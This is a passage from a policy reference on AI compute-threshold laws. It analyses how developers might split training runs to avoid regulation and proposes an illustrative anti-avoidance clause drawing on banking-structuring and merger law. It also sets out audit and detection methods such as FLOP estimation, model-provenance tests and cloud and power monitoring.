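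To be useful for a series of releases, such experiments should also compare one large modification with several small ones of the same total size. If three rounds of fine-tuning at 10% changed a model more than one round at 30%, a simple sum of compute would understate the effect of releasing in steps. The study's protocol doesn't include this comparison, but it could.

### Whether behavioural tests can miss small steps

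A behavioural test has the same weakness as a compute test if it compares each version only with the one before. In the profile example, each update moves the model by 0.4 points, so a regulator that resets the baseline after every update never finds a change above 1. The additive property of the L1 distance helps only if someone adds up the steps or measures from a fixed version.

Adding the steps can also overstate the change. If one update raises an ability by 0.4 and another lowers it by 0.4, the steps sum to 0.8, although the model's profile is back where it began. The sum is never less than the direct distance between the baseline and the latest version. If the measurements are accurate, a sum below the limit therefore means the overall change is below it too, and a regulator can use the sum as a first check. If the sum exceeds the limit, the developer can compare the two versions directly.

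Measurement error makes a direct comparison with the original model more important. A model's answers vary somewhat between runs, and a developer might dismiss each small change in a series because it was within that variation. The direct comparison could still show the combined effect clearly.

Some models also change without separate releases. Pacchiardi and colleagues discuss models that keep learning from their users, whose weights may change every day. A rule that tests each release would miss these changes, but a regulator can still compare the model with its last assessed version at set intervals. The provider can't easily avoid these comparisons by predicting the changes, as it might for some high-risk systems. Pacchiardi and colleagues find no current technique that could set a limit on how far a model's behaviour will change without access to the new data, and they doubt that one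 will appear soon.

The study's measure does not count better prompts, new software tools or arrangements in which several copies of a model work together, because these leave the model itself unchanged. A developer could make a product much more capable through a series of such additions without affecting the compute total or the comparison of models.

For changes that do alter the model, the developer should keep a copy of the last fully assessed version and run it on the same tests as each later release. Old scores are not an adequate substitute, because the developer may have since changed the questions, prompts or tools.

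## Writing an anti-avoidance clause

A counting rule specifies what a developer must add up, and therefore what it may leave out. The one-third test creates a gap in the EU, and California's failure to add up affiliates' compute may create another. A legislature can close each gap once it knows about it, but developers can read the rule and plan around any gaps that remain. A general anti-avoidance clause treats the parts of a divided project as one, even if nobody foresaw that particular division. However, under such a clause a developer can no longer work out its duties by arithmetic alone.

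American banking law has both kinds of rule: a simple daily count that banks can apply, and a general rule that covers people who plan around it. Banks must report cash transactions of more than $10,000, and for this purpose they don't add together deposits made on different business days. A customer who deposits $9,900 on each of several days therefore triggers no report. But FinCEN's *Suspicious Activity Reporting (Structuring)* (2005), a ruling by the US Treasury's financial crimes bureau, explains that the customer still breaks the law if the aim was to avoid the report.

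The threshold provisions of the four AI laws contain no anti-avoidance clause, and none forbids developers from splitting their training to stay below the threshold. These provisions are Article 51 of the EU AI Act and the definitions in California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's Senate Bill 315. The AI Act's recitals mention circumvention, but they concern operators outside the EU whose systems produce output for use inside it.

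The European Commission can decide that a model poses systemic risk even if it is below 10^25 FLOP, which partly substitutes for an anti-avoidance clause. The state definitions include no such power. A state regulator that suspected a split would have to argue that the counting rules already covered it, or rely on general legal doctrines against sham arrangements.

### Rules that depend on purpose

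The closest existing model is Article 13 of the Digital Markets Act, which the European Union adopted in 2022 to regulate the largest online platforms. The Act presumes that a company is a "gatekeeper", with special duties, if its size and number of users exceed set thresholds. Under Article 13, companies may not "segment, divide, subdivide, fragment or split" their services to circumvent these thresholds, whether by contractual, commercial, technical or any other means. If the European Commission suspects a split, it can demand the information it needs to find out. If a company has split its services, the Commission can still designate it as a gatekeeper.

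A good definition can prevent splitting without requiring a regulator to prove why a company did it. When the Commission designated Apple as a gatekeeper in September 2023, Apple argued that its Safari web browser was three browsers, one each for phones, tablets and computers, and that only the phone version qualified. The Commission treated Safari as a single service and did not have to show why Apple had divided it that way. The lifecycle rule in the Commission's AI guidelines similarly treats all of a provider's training stages as part of one model.

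The U.S. Code's *Structuring transactions to evade reporting requirement prohibited* makes it a crime to split cash transactions "for the purpose of evading" the reporting rules. The maximum sentence is five years in prison, or ten in aggravated cases. FFIEC's *Appendix G*, part of a manual for American bank examiners, quotes the regulatory definition of structuring. The definition covers people acting alone or together, any amount of cash, one or more banks, and one or more days, so only the purpose distinguishes the offence from ordinary banking.

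In *Ratzlaf et ux. v. United States* (1994), the U.S. Supreme Court considered whether an offender has to know that structuring, or splitting up transactions to avoid reporting requirements, is illegal. Waldemar Ratzlaf brought $100,000 in cash to a Reno casino to put toward a $160,000 blackjack debt and learned that the casino would have to report it. He then went from bank to bank buying cashier's checks for less than $10,000 each, and he admitted that he wanted to avoid the reports. The court reversed his conviction by five votes to four because a separate provision reserved criminal penalties for "willful" violations, and the trial judge had told the jury that the prosecution didn't need to prove Ratzlaf knew structuring was illegal.

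The majority also pointed out that people split transactions for reasons that aren't sinister. A shopkeeper might bring $9,500 to the bank twice a week to reduce the risk of a tax audit, and someone else might fear that a report would attract burglars. In an older example, the Stamp Act of 1862 taxed checks of $20 or more, and a person could lawfully avoid the tax by paying a $20 debt with two $10 checks.

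According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Structuring*, many pending cases collapsed after the decision because investigators had generally not collected evidence of what the defendants knew about the law. Congress removed the willfulness requirement in September 1994, so prosecutors now have to prove only that the defendant acted to evade the report. A drafter can avoid the same problem by stating which mental state the clause requires. Three possible requirements, from easiest to hardest to prove, are knowing that a threshold exists, trying to stay below it, and knowing that the method is unlawful.

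A clause with a purpose test should also apply only if the parts, added together, exceed the threshold. Cash rules can do without this limit, but compute rules need it. A developer that stops training at 9 units because the threshold is 10 has a motive like Ratzlaf's, but all of its compute has been counted.

### Rules that join transactions whatever the motive

Merger law treats some separate transactions as one, regardless of motive. Companies must notify the European Commission of mergers above certain turnover thresholds. When a buyer acquires part of a business, the EU merger regulation counts only the turnover of that part on the seller's side (European Union, 2004). The parties could therefore avoid notification by dividing one large sale into several small ones. The regulation prevents this by treating two or more such transactions between the same parties within two years as a single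 merger that takes place on the date of the last transaction.

Suppose a large company buys a division with €150 million of EU turnover and, 20 months later, buys a second division of the same size from the same seller. The regulation's main test requires more than €250 million on each side. Neither purchase is large enough alone, but together they total €300 million and meet the test, even if nobody had thought of the second sale at the time of the first. The rule is easy to apply, but companies can plan around it just as easily. If the parties had waited 25 months, the rule would not have combined the two sales.

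American tax courts use a more flexible method called the step-transaction doctrine, under which they may tax several formally separate steps as one transaction. They have developed three tests for this:

| Test | Courts join the steps if | Equivalent in a training effort |
|---|---|---|
| Binding commitment | The parties were already bound to take the later step when they took the first | The pretraining contract also requires continued pretraining |
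| End result | The parties intended the steps from the start as parts of a single plan | A planning document describes the 12-unit model before pretraining begins |
| Mutual interdependence | The earlier step would have been pointless without the later one | Nobody has any use for the 8-unit checkpoint by itself |

The binding-commitment test is the narrowest. In Commissioner v. Gordon (1968), a telephone company distributed about 57% of a subsidiary's shares in 1961 and the rest in 1963. Its shareholders wanted the courts to treat this as one distribution, which would have spared them tax. The Supreme Court refused because the company had no binding commitment to make the second distribution when it made the first. If a compute rule used this test, developers could escape the rule by leaving the later stage out of the contract.

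The interdependence test is also a poor fit, because a pretrained checkpoint is usually valuable by itself. The end-result test is the most useful of the three for training. It depends on evidence of a plan, and a recital of the AI Act quoted by Pistillo and Villalobos notes that training takes considerable planning, including allocating computing resources in advance.

### Choices for the drafter

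The four models differ on the points that a compute clause has to settle:

| Model | Is motive relevant? | What joins the parts | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital Markets Act | Yes | They belong to one service | None stated |
| Structuring offence | Yes | The purpose of evading a report | None |
| Merger regulation | No | The same parties | Two years |
| Step-transaction doctrine | Under the end-result test | A commitment, a plan or interdependence | No fixed period |

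A drafter can use an effect test for some cases and a purpose test for others. A rule in the eCFR, the online edition of US federal regulations, does this for money carried across the border. Travellers must report more than $10,000 carried "at one time". The rule adds together everything a person carries on one calendar day, whatever the reason, but adds together amounts from different days only if the person was trying to evade the reporting requirement.

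A compute clause could rely on the relationship between the developers, whereas the border rule relies on dates. Training runs on the same model within one corporate group would always count together, but runs by independent companies would count together only if the companies had agreed to train the model jointly. Such an agreement is easier to prove than a motive. It is also a better reason for imposing safety duties, because a 12-unit model is equally capable whether or not its developers were trying to avoid the threshold. Motive would then affect only the penalties.

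The clause must also specify which links cause two training runs to be counted together. A consultation draft by AMLA, the EU's anti-money-laundering authority, treats transactions as linked if they have a similar origin, destination and purpose, or other relevant characteristics, over a specific period. For training runs, the most important link is shared weights, which show that both runs contributed to the same model. But anyone who downloads a public model has that link with its developer, so the clause should also require common control or a shared plan, and treat timing only as evidence of a plan.

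The look-back period should therefore limit when a regulator may infer that two companies planned their runs together, not which compute counts. That inference weakens as the gap between the runs grows, but an 8-unit checkpoint contains just as much training after three years as after one. If a group could drop the first 8 units from its total after two years, it could avoid the threshold just by storing the checkpoint and waiting.

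The duties should begin when the companies know that their combined training will pass the threshold of 10 units. Suppose one company finishes the 8 units of pretraining in January and agrees in June that a second company will add 2.5 units. They finish in September, and the regulator finds out the following March. If the duties applied from the first run, the first company would have broken them in January, before there was any joint project. If they applied from discovery, the companies would have had no duties until six months after they finished, and they would have had a reason not to report the project. The best starting date is therefore June, when they agreed to the second run. This also matches the EU's notification rule and California's reference to what a developer "intends to use".

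The regulator should have to prove that the runs share weights and that the developers are connected. It may be unable to prove what two companies said in private, so it is reasonable to presume a joint project when the visible facts point strongly to one. The developers know why they trained the model, so they are well placed to rebut that presumption. The Digital Markets Act similarly lets companies that meet its quantitative thresholds contest the presumption that they are gatekeepers, provided they offer substantiated arguments.

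Whatever else the clause says, it should exempt real savings of compute, the ordinary supply of chips or cloud services, and independent work on openly released weights. An exemption for "safety training" or "maintenance" would be riskier, because a developer could put either label on a large training run.

### An illustrative clause

The clause below is this reference's own illustration and does not come from any law. "Affiliate" has the meaning that SB 53 gives it.

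> 1. Two training runs count as one if the later run starts from or incorporates weights from the earlier run, and the persons who directed the runs (a) are the same person or affiliates, or (b) agreed, before the later run ended, how they would train the resulting model together.
>
> 2. The regulator must prove the facts in paragraph 1. It may presume an agreement if the earlier developer supplied weights that it had not released to the public, and the later run began within two years of that supply and used more than a tenth of the threshold. Either developer may rebut the presumption by showing that it planned its training independently.
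>
> 3. If the combined compute exceeds the threshold, the person who directed the last run and any affiliate that took part owe the duties under this law. The duties begin when that person knows, or ought to know, that the total will exceed the threshold. Each participant must give the others its compute figures.
>
> 4. A person who divides, transfers or relabels training to keep compute out of the total is also liable to a penalty. The regulator must prove this purpose, but need not prove that the person knew the conduct was unlawful.
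>
> 5. Paragraph 1 does not apply to an unaffiliated person who modifies publicly released weights without an agreement described in paragraph 1(b), or to a person who only supplies chips, computing services, data or a licence. Using less compute does not breach paragraph 4.

The two-year period comes from the merger regulation. The limit of a tenth is meant to protect customers who make small adjustments to a licensed model. It is a placeholder, and a legislature would need evidence before settling on a figure. The last sentence of paragraph 4 is there because of Ratzlaf.

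Paragraph 1 leaves out distillation because a student model may inherit no weights from its teacher. A general clause shouldn't implicitly reverse the Commission's express exclusion of the teacher's training. If a legislature wants to count some of the teacher's compute, it should change the counting rule.

### Three versions of the worked model

In the first version, three subsidiaries of one group train the model in stages of 8, 2.5 and 1.5 units. Each later stage starts from the previous stage's weights and the subsidiaries are affiliates, so paragraph 1(a) counts all 12 units together. The regulator doesn't have to ask why the group used three companies, and the result would be the same if the group had spread the stages over five years. If the group had planned all 12 units from the start, the duties would begin during pretraining. The group would face a penalty only if the regulator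 could prove the purpose in paragraph 4, for example from a memo recommending separate subsidiaries to keep each total below 10.

Here the clause would change most in California, since the Commission can probably join such stages already if one parent planned them.

In the second version, two independent companies agree that one will pretrain the model and the other will do the remaining 4 units. Paragraph 1(b) joins the stages, so the second company owes the duties for a 12-unit model. If the companies had a good commercial reason, such as one having spare chips and the other having better data, they would owe the duties but no penalty.

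The clause makes a bigger difference if the second company stops after continued pretraining. Its 2.5 units would not meet the one-third test, but under the clause the total is 10.5. A regulator without a copy of the agreement could use the presumption if the checkpoint was unreleased and the second company started within two years. The second company could rebut the presumption by showing, for instance, that it had bought a finished checkpoint at auction and then chosen its own data, training method and budget.

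In the third version, the first company publishes its 8-unit model, and a stranger downloads the weights and adds 4 units. The finished model again contains 12 units, and the runs share weights. But the clause does not join the runs, because the two parties are not affiliates and have no agreement, and the presumption doesn't apply to public weights.

This is normally the right result, because the 12 units were never a single effort that someone split up. The first company would have trained its model whether or not the stranger existed, and it can't supervise everyone who downloads the weights. If a stranger's work could bring a publisher under the clause, the publisher's safest course would be to stop releasing weights.

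The 12-unit model may still need a safety assessment under the rules on modifiers. Under the Commission's one-third test, the stranger becomes a provider because the 4 added units are half of the original compute. For smaller additions, a legislature could use the sum condition from the Commission's April 2025 draft, which applies without implying that the stranger was avoiding the law.

An open release shouldn't protect companies that use it to hide an agreement. Two companies might agree to build a 12-unit model together, and the first might then publish the checkpoint so that the second could claim to have no connection to it. Paragraph 1(b) would still cover them, but the regulator would have to prove the agreement without the presumption. Useful evidence would be that the second company reserved chips for this model before the release, or that the first company's engineers helped design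 the later training.

### Objections and replies

The most serious drawback of a general clause is uncertainty. Companies often talk to each other, and it may be hard to say when technical advice about a licensed model becomes an agreement to train it together. Advance rulings would help by letting a developer describe its plan to the regulator before training and receive a written answer. The answer would bind the regulator as long as the description was complete and accurate. Since developers allocate compute well in advance, they would often have time to ask.

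An agency can make its answers useful to others by publishing them, as FinCEN did in 2005 when it released its reply to a letter without naming the enquirer. But that ruling explains the law in general terms and doesn't decide whether a particular customer was structuring. Rulings on individual training plans would take more work and technical staff, and developers would have to reveal confidential plans. A ruling that took six months would also be of little use to a company with idle chips.

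The clause might also discourage lawful reuse of models. A small company could turn down a useful checkpoint for fear of inheriting someone else's 8 units. Paragraph 5 protects the most common kind of reuse with a safe harbour, a description of conduct that is definitely outside the rule. But people who want to avoid a law will arrange their conduct to fit a safe harbour, so the protection for open weights requires that the weights be published and that there be no agreement.

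American experience with structuring suggests that the worry about lawful conduct is justified. TIGTA's *Criminal Investigation Enforced Structuring Laws Primarily Against Legal Source Funds* (2017), an audit by the inspector general for the US tax authorities, examined the Internal Revenue Service's seizures in these cases. The money was legal in 91% of the 278 sampled investigations where the auditors could determine its source. The owners included restaurants, jewellers and petrol stations. In most cases, investigators relied on the pattern of transactions and did not question the owner before seizing the money. Owners gave reasonable explanations in 54 cases, and in most of those the auditors found no sign that anyone had checked the explanation.

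The people in the 91% may still have structured their deposits, because the offence doesn't depend on where the money came from. But the figure shows that a programme intended to disrupt criminal enterprises mostly reached businesses that didn't appear to be criminal. TIGTA's audit summary also cites a press report that owners had to prove their own innocence and that many gave up. The Internal Revenue Service changed its policy in October 2014 and now pursues legally earned money only in exceptional circumstances. It later invited about 1,800 owners to ask for their money back.

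A compute clause, by contrast, would apply to a fairly small number of well-advised companies, and a mistake would usually lead to an unnecessary safety assessment rather than a shop losing its bank balance. Even so, a pattern alone shouldn't be enough. FFIEC tells bank staff to check a customer's history before assuming that deposits of $9,900 on a Monday and again on the Wednesday are structuring. A regulator should be just as cautious about two training runs of 9 units each. A drafter could require the regulator to consider the developer's explanation, and answer it in writing, before relying on the presumption.

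Intent is hard to prove, and well-advised companies are unlikely to write down that they split a training run to escape a law. The illustrative clause reduces this problem by imposing the ordinary duties without proof of intent. Penalties still require that proof, so paragraph 4 would probably succeed only against careless developers or with a whistleblower's help. The regulator would have a better chance if it could demand information on suspicion, as it can under the Digital Markets Act. Presuming the purpose as well would make the penalty easier to impose, but it would repeat the unfairness that the American auditors found.

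## Checking records for a divided training effort

Counting rules and anti-avoidance clauses work only if someone can find out which training runs went into a model and how much compute each used. Most of that evidence is in the developer's own files. An auditor can calculate the total compute from them and should then look for outside evidence, in case the files are incomplete.

### From the training plan to a list of runs

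The audit should begin with the training plan, the budget and the chip reservations. Developers draw these up before pretraining, so they show which later stages the developer already had in mind. The auditor needs the original dated versions and any revisions. If a plan for 12 units became a plan for 8 a week before training began, the auditor should ask why, though there may be a good reason, such as losing a supply of chips.

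The auditor next lists every run and every saved checkpoint. Scheduling logs record which chips worked on which job and when, and storage logs record the checkpoints. To test whether the list is complete, the auditor can compare it with the chip time the developer paid for. Under the assumptions set out below, the three stages of the worked model take about 8.4 million chip-hours at the EU scale. If the developer bought 10 million, it has to explain the other 1.6 million. Evaluations, failed runs and serving customers could account for them, but so could an unlisted second reinforcement-learning stage, which would need only about 1.1 million.

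Records spread over several sites aren't suspicious in themselves. The largest training runs need well over 100 megawatts, which is hard to obtain in one place, and *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) reports that several AI laboratories already use more than one data centre. The auditor still needs the logs from every site and from any contractor that did part of the work.

The auditor then establishes which weights each run started from and which data it used. A run's configuration file normally names the checkpoint it loaded. The auditor can recognize a renamed checkpoint by its cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from a file's contents, because identical files have identical hashes. But changing a single weight changes the hash, so files with different hashes may still be closely related. The auditor should also ask whether a model generated any of the data, which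 model it was, and how many tokens it produced, including those the developer threw away.

This work produces a family tree of runs. The model's total is the compute of every run from which it inherits weights, counting each run once, plus the compute for any data generation that the law includes. The auditor ignores project and company names when calculating the total, but still needs to know who directed each run to decide who owes the legal duties.

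### Converting chip time into FLOP

Scheduling logs give chips and hours, not operations. The European Commission converts them with this formula:

training compute = number of chips × seconds × peak speed × utilisation

Peak speed is the most operations a chip could perform per second, and utilisation is the share of that speed it achieves on average. Suppose the developer of the worked model has 10,000 H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip with a peak speed of 989 trillion FLOP per second (989 TFLOP/s), and achieves 40% utilisation. Together the chips perform 10,000 × 989 × 10^12 × 0.4, or about 3.96 × 10^18 FLOP per second. That is about 3.4 × 10^23 a day, which gives the following times:

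| Run | Starts from | Days | Compute (FLOP) | Total for the lineage (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Random weights | 23.4 | 8 × 10^24 | 8 × 10^24 |
| Continued pretraining | Last pretraining checkpoint | 7.3 | 2.5 × 10^24 | 1.05 × 10^25 |
| Reinforcement learning | Last checkpoint of continued pretraining | 4.4 | 1.5 × 10^24 | 1.2 × 10^25 |

The whole effort takes about 35 days. At the California scale, the same chips would need nearly a year. If the number of chips changes during a run, the auditor applies the formula to each period and adds the results.

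Utilisation is the easiest input to get wrong. Monitoring software often reports the share of time a chip was busy, which can be far higher than the share of its peak speed it achieved. If an auditor entered 95% instead of 40%, the 8-unit pretraining stage would appear to be 19 units. Peak speed also depends on the number format. The 989 figure is for 16-bit arithmetic, and an H100 is about twice as fast in 8-bit arithmetic, so an auditor who used 989 for an 8-bit run could miss half the operations. Utilisation may also be lower in reinforcement learning than in pretraining, because chips tend to be less efficient at generating text than at training on it. The auditor should ask for a separate measurement for each stage.

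The formula based on parameters and tokens is an independent check on the chip records. For the pretraining stage, 100 billion parameters and 13.3 trillion tokens should give the same 8 × 10^24. If the token count implies only 6 × 10^24, the utilisation estimate may be too high, or the chips may have spent a quarter of their time on work missing from the list of runs.

### What the 30% margin allows

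Providers may choose their own estimation method if, in their "best judgement", the result is accurate to within 30% of the figure they report. The European Commission allows this margin because precise figures can be hard to obtain, especially before training ends. A provider could therefore report 9.9 × 10^24 FLOP when the true total is as high as about 1.29 × 10^25. Any reported figure above about 7.7 × 10^24 could belong to a model that is over the threshold.

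A small change to one assumption can move an estimate below the threshold. If the developer in the worked model assumed 31% utilisation when it really achieved 40%, the estimates for all three stages would shrink in proportion and the total would fall from 12 units to 9.3. The true figure is 29% higher than the estimate, so the estimate is within the margin even though it is below the threshold and the true figure is above it.

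The margin, however, excuses only honest uncertainty, so a developer that has measured 40% utilisation can't in its best judgement report a total based on 31%. The AI Act's threshold also has no margin, so a model that took 12 units is above it whatever the estimate was. Providers must document their assumptions, their method and the remaining uncertainty, and an auditor should read that document before looking at the reported total. If the developer picked the lowest plausible value for every input, the errors all lower the total, which wouldn't normally happen by chance.

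### When the developer should have notified

The two-week period for notifying the Commission starts no later than the day the model crosses 10^25. It can start much earlier, because the provider is expected to estimate the model's total training compute before pretraining. According to the European Commission, notification may be due before training is complete if the provider can reasonably foresee that the model is reasonably likely to cross the threshold. The estimate should therefore include any later stage the developer will probably carry out, even if the developer calls it "optional".

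If the developer approves a plan for all 12 units on 15 February, it must notify the Commission by 1 March, the day it starts pretraining. If it had planned only pretraining and decided on 20 March to add the second stage, the deadline would be 3 April. The running total passes 10 units on 30 March, so a developer that claimed not to have foreseen this would say it had until 13 April. It would have finished the model by then, since reinforcement learning ends on 5 April.

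The auditor can use these dates to find stages that the developer planned but left out of its estimate. If the developer estimated 8 units in February but had already reserved 10,000 chips until 5 April, it had reserved them for about 12 days longer than pretraining needed. The extra days don't prove that it planned another stage, because it might have wanted the chips for another model. A draft schedule for reinforcement learning, or a contract with the firm that would supply the tasks, would be better evidence.

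A late notification doesn't postpone the other duties. If a provider fails to notify, the Commission can designate the model as one with systemic risk, and the provider's duties apply from when the model met the condition, not from the designation.

### Testing whether one model descends from another

If a developer denies that its model started from another company's checkpoint, statistical tests on the models may provide evidence. Researchers have developed several such tests, which differ mainly in what the tester needs access to.

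Full access to both sets of weights gives the clearest results, because a finished model keeps traces of the random weights it started from. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that matches each internal unit of one model with the most similar unit of the other. Units in the same position tend to match if the models share an ancestor, while matches between unrelated models are random. Someone could defeat this test by shuffling a model's units, which doesn't change its behaviour. A second version withstands shuffling, and it still detected the relationship after the researchers retrained individual layers from scratch.

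A tester without access to the weights can still query the suspected descendant. Language models remember text from late in their training slightly better than text from early on. In *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference*, Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (2025) measure the probability the suspected model assigns to passages from the earlier model's training data, and check whether it tends to be higher for passages that came later in that training. If the earlier developer shuffled its data, as most do, an unrelated model's probabilities would match that order only by chance. The tester needs the data in its original order, which the earlier developer may not want to share.

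Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025), in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, test whether one model descends from another using only the models' answers. They give both models random prompts and count how often the next token is the same, then compare this with how often the suspected descendant agrees with control models that are not its ancestors.

| Test | Access | Tested on | Result | What it can miss |
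|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues | Both sets of weights | 210 pairs drawn from 21 models | Found all 69 related pairs | Distilled models; shuffled units, in the simple version |
| Kuditipudi and colleagues | Queries to the later model; the earlier model's ordered training data | More than 40 fine-tuned models of 1 to 12 billion parameters | p-value of about 10^-8 or less in all but six cases | Some small models whose quality fine-tuning had badly damaged |
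| Nikolić and colleagues | Queries to both models and to controls | More than 600 models of up to 4 billion parameters | 90–95% precision, 80–90% recall | Heavily modified models; deliberate concealment |

A p-value is the probability of getting a result at least this strong if the models were unrelated, so a p-value of 10^-8 means that unrelated models would very rarely produce such a result. Precision is the share of the test's positive results that are correct. Recall is the share of real descendants that the test finds, so a recall of 80% to 90% means that it misses between one in ten and one in five of them.

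The query-only test is the least suitable for proving a case. Kuditipudi and colleagues found that models trained separately on similar data can behave more alike than a model and its real descendant, and Zhu and colleagues had the same problem when comparing outputs. The control models are meant to correct for this, but they have to be well chosen. The precision figure also comes from collections in which derived models were common. A regulator that screened a population with few of them would see more false alarms for each correct result. The test still takes few resources, so it is useful for deciding where to look.

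Detecting a split training effort depends on how much further training a test can withstand. Zhu and colleagues identified a related model that had received additional training equal to 37.5% of the original budget. The continued pretraining in the worked model adds less than that, at 31%, but both later stages together add 50%. Kuditipudi and colleagues obtained a p-value below 10^-4 for a model trained on 2.3 trillion further tokens, though they needed 256 million tokens of queries. Neither result establishes how much further training would make the tests fail.

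Distillation is a bigger gap, because Zhu and colleagues define two models as independent if they began from separate random weights, even if one learned from the other's outputs. Their test therefore can't find the unreleased teacher model behind a small commercial student model. This matters less under the EU's counting rule, which doesn't include the teacher's training in the student's total. A legislature that decided to count the teacher's training would have to rely on dataset records.

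A model can also have several parents, for example if it was made by merging other models. *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (2026) proposes a method that picks out similar models one at a time until no distinctly similar ones remain. The resulting set should contain all the true relatives, at a confidence level chosen in advance. But the tester must start with the right candidates, and an outsider won't have a checkpoint that its developer never released.

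A positive result establishes that two models are related, but not how much compute either took, who paid for it, or whether the companies had an agreement. The models may be related only because both descend from a third. The tests can still reveal errors in a developer's documentation. Kuditipudi and colleagues found strong evidence (p = 10^-60) that Pythia-2.8b-deduped, an openly available research model, was trained on a different version of its dataset than its documentation stated.

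### Cloud and power records

Many developers rent their chips from cloud companies, which have records that the developers can't edit. *Governing Through the Cloud*, a 2024 paper by Heim and colleagues, argues that these companies already hold most of the information needed to tell whether a job is large-scale training and how much compute it uses, without seeing the customer's code or data.

*Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible* (Seferis and Fist, 2026) extends this idea to training that a customer spreads over several accounts or cloud companies. Each cloud company would verify its customers' identities and report large jobs to a central body. That body would look at each job's compute, speed and traffic between machines, and mark any job that might be training. It would then add up each customer's marked jobs, whether they ran one after another or ran at the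 same time and exchanged data. A customer whose total passed the legal threshold would face an inspection. To catch the pieces, the body has to collect reports on jobs far below the threshold. Seferis and Fist suggest reporting from 10^24 operations where the legal limit is 10^26. If the reporting level were likewise a hundredth of the limit in the worked model, all three of its stages would be large enough to report.

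Seferis and Fist argue for their method by reasoning through scenarios and haven't tried it on real cloud records. Its most obvious weakness is that it adds up jobs by customer, so the central body would count two subsidiaries or partners as separate customers if they rent chips under their own names. Handing a partly trained model from one to the other also leaves little trace in network traffic, because a checkpoint with 100 billion parameters takes up about 200 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter and the companies need to move it only once. To close this gap, the central body would need to know which customers are affiliates, and large customers would have to declare which weights each job starts from.

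The method also includes a limit on computing speed, set so that a developer who stayed under it would need at least three years to train a frontier model. For a training run of 10^26 operations, the limit is roughly 2,700 H100s at 40% utilisation. Seferis and Fist accept false alarms because few companies can afford frontier training. The same calculation for the EU's 10^25 threshold gives about 270 chips, and far more companies rent that many for ordinary work.

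Training at several sites at once is easier to spot because the sites must keep exchanging updates. Newer methods cut this traffic about 500-fold, but the experiments that Seferis and Fist cite used only 32 chips and models of up to a billion parameters. They concede that their approach would fail if developers could train the parts of a frontier model almost independently and combine them at the end. Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* also recommends that cloud companies share information through a government programme, and describes monitoring as fairly easy while so few firms own large data centres.

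All of this depends on the cloud company recognising training. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) used readings such as power draw and memory use to identify training with 98.2% accuracy overall. Accuracy fell to between 43% and 87% on the most difficult kinds of job they hadn't prepared for, including disguised ones.

A developer with its own data centre has no cloud company to keep independent records, but a regulator could meter the building's power supply. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) simulated such a meter in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*. It detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs with a false-alarm rate of 1%. The best disguise they found hid training from many five-minute readings, but a full day of readings still exposed at least 87% of the runs. A meter could reveal a run missing from the developer's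 list, but not which model the run belonged to.

### Whistleblowers and complaints

Employees may know things that aren't in any log, such as why a company moved the last stage of training to a subsidiary. SB 53 protects some of them from retaliation if they report a violation to the Attorney General, and it requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. But these protections cover only employees who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. The people most likely to know about a split are lawyers, finance staff and the engineers who schedule the chips, and many of them would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

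The protections also apply only to employees of a frontier developer. If a company has stayed below the threshold, or it is unclear whether it has, its employees can't be sure they are covered. A drafter could avoid this by protecting anyone who reasonably believes that their employer has left compute out of a total.

Article 87 of the EU AI Act applies the general whistleblower directive to reports of infringements, and the directive's protection isn't limited to safety staff. According to the European Commission, firms that build products on a model can also lodge a reasoned complaint against its provider. A customer that had received compute figures from two companies in a chain might be the first to notice that the figures are inconsistent.

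### Who can demand the records

The European Commission has the widest powers. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to request information, evaluate models itself, require a provider to reduce risks or recall a model, and fine a provider up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Article 101 of the Act also allows it to fine providers for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers to an information request. An auditor's list of runs is therefore a good basis for a request, because a developer that leaves a run out of its reply risks a penalty for the omission as well as for the missed notification. The Commission must keep trade secrets confidential, so secrecy is a weak reason to withhold training logs.

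California's sanctions are much lighter. The Attorney General can seek up to $1 million per violation from a large frontier developer, about 1% of the cost of 10^26 operations at the price Pistillo and Villalobos cite. Unlike the EU, California does not require developers under SB 53 to notify the regulator that a model will cross the threshold, so the state has no early estimate to compare with the final total.

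From 1 January 2028, Illinois will require large frontier developers to undergo a yearly independent audit. The audit could uncover a stage that a covered developer left out, but it won't reach a company that has avoided becoming a frontier developer, which is the kind of company a rule against splitting is meant to catch. A legislature could require developers to keep a compute ledger from a much lower level, perhaps a tenth of the threshold, and to pass the figures on with the weights. Every stage of the worked model would then have a record.

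Research on detection treats divided training as something that might happen. Seferis and Fist reason from hypothetical scenarios, and Rahman and Tajdari staged the disguised runs in their experiments. Cursor's Composer 2 did combine two companies' training, but neither company had an evident need to hide this from a regulator. The Commission couldn't compel anyone to produce training records before August 2026, so a developer could have split a run before then without any regulator in Europe being able to find out.

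## Deciding whether compute should be the only trigger

Whether a developer would split its training depends on how much it would save by doing so. For the largest models, the saving is probably smaller than the cost of dividing the work. The motive is stronger for models just above a threshold. A law could catch some of these with a second trigger that doesn't depend on the compute total.

### Who gains from splitting

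The largest training run estimate that Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI models, had published as of September 2025 was 5 × 10^26 FLOP. To bring a model of that size under California's threshold, a developer would need five separately counted parts of exactly 10^26 operations each, or in practice six, since nobody can plan a run that precisely. Getting under the EU's upper threshold would take at least fifty parts. Under cumulative accounting, the developer could argue for counting the parts separately only if unconnected companies trained them, so it would have to hand an unreleased frontier model to several outside firms in turn. A model at 1.2 times the threshold, like the worked model, needs only two parts.

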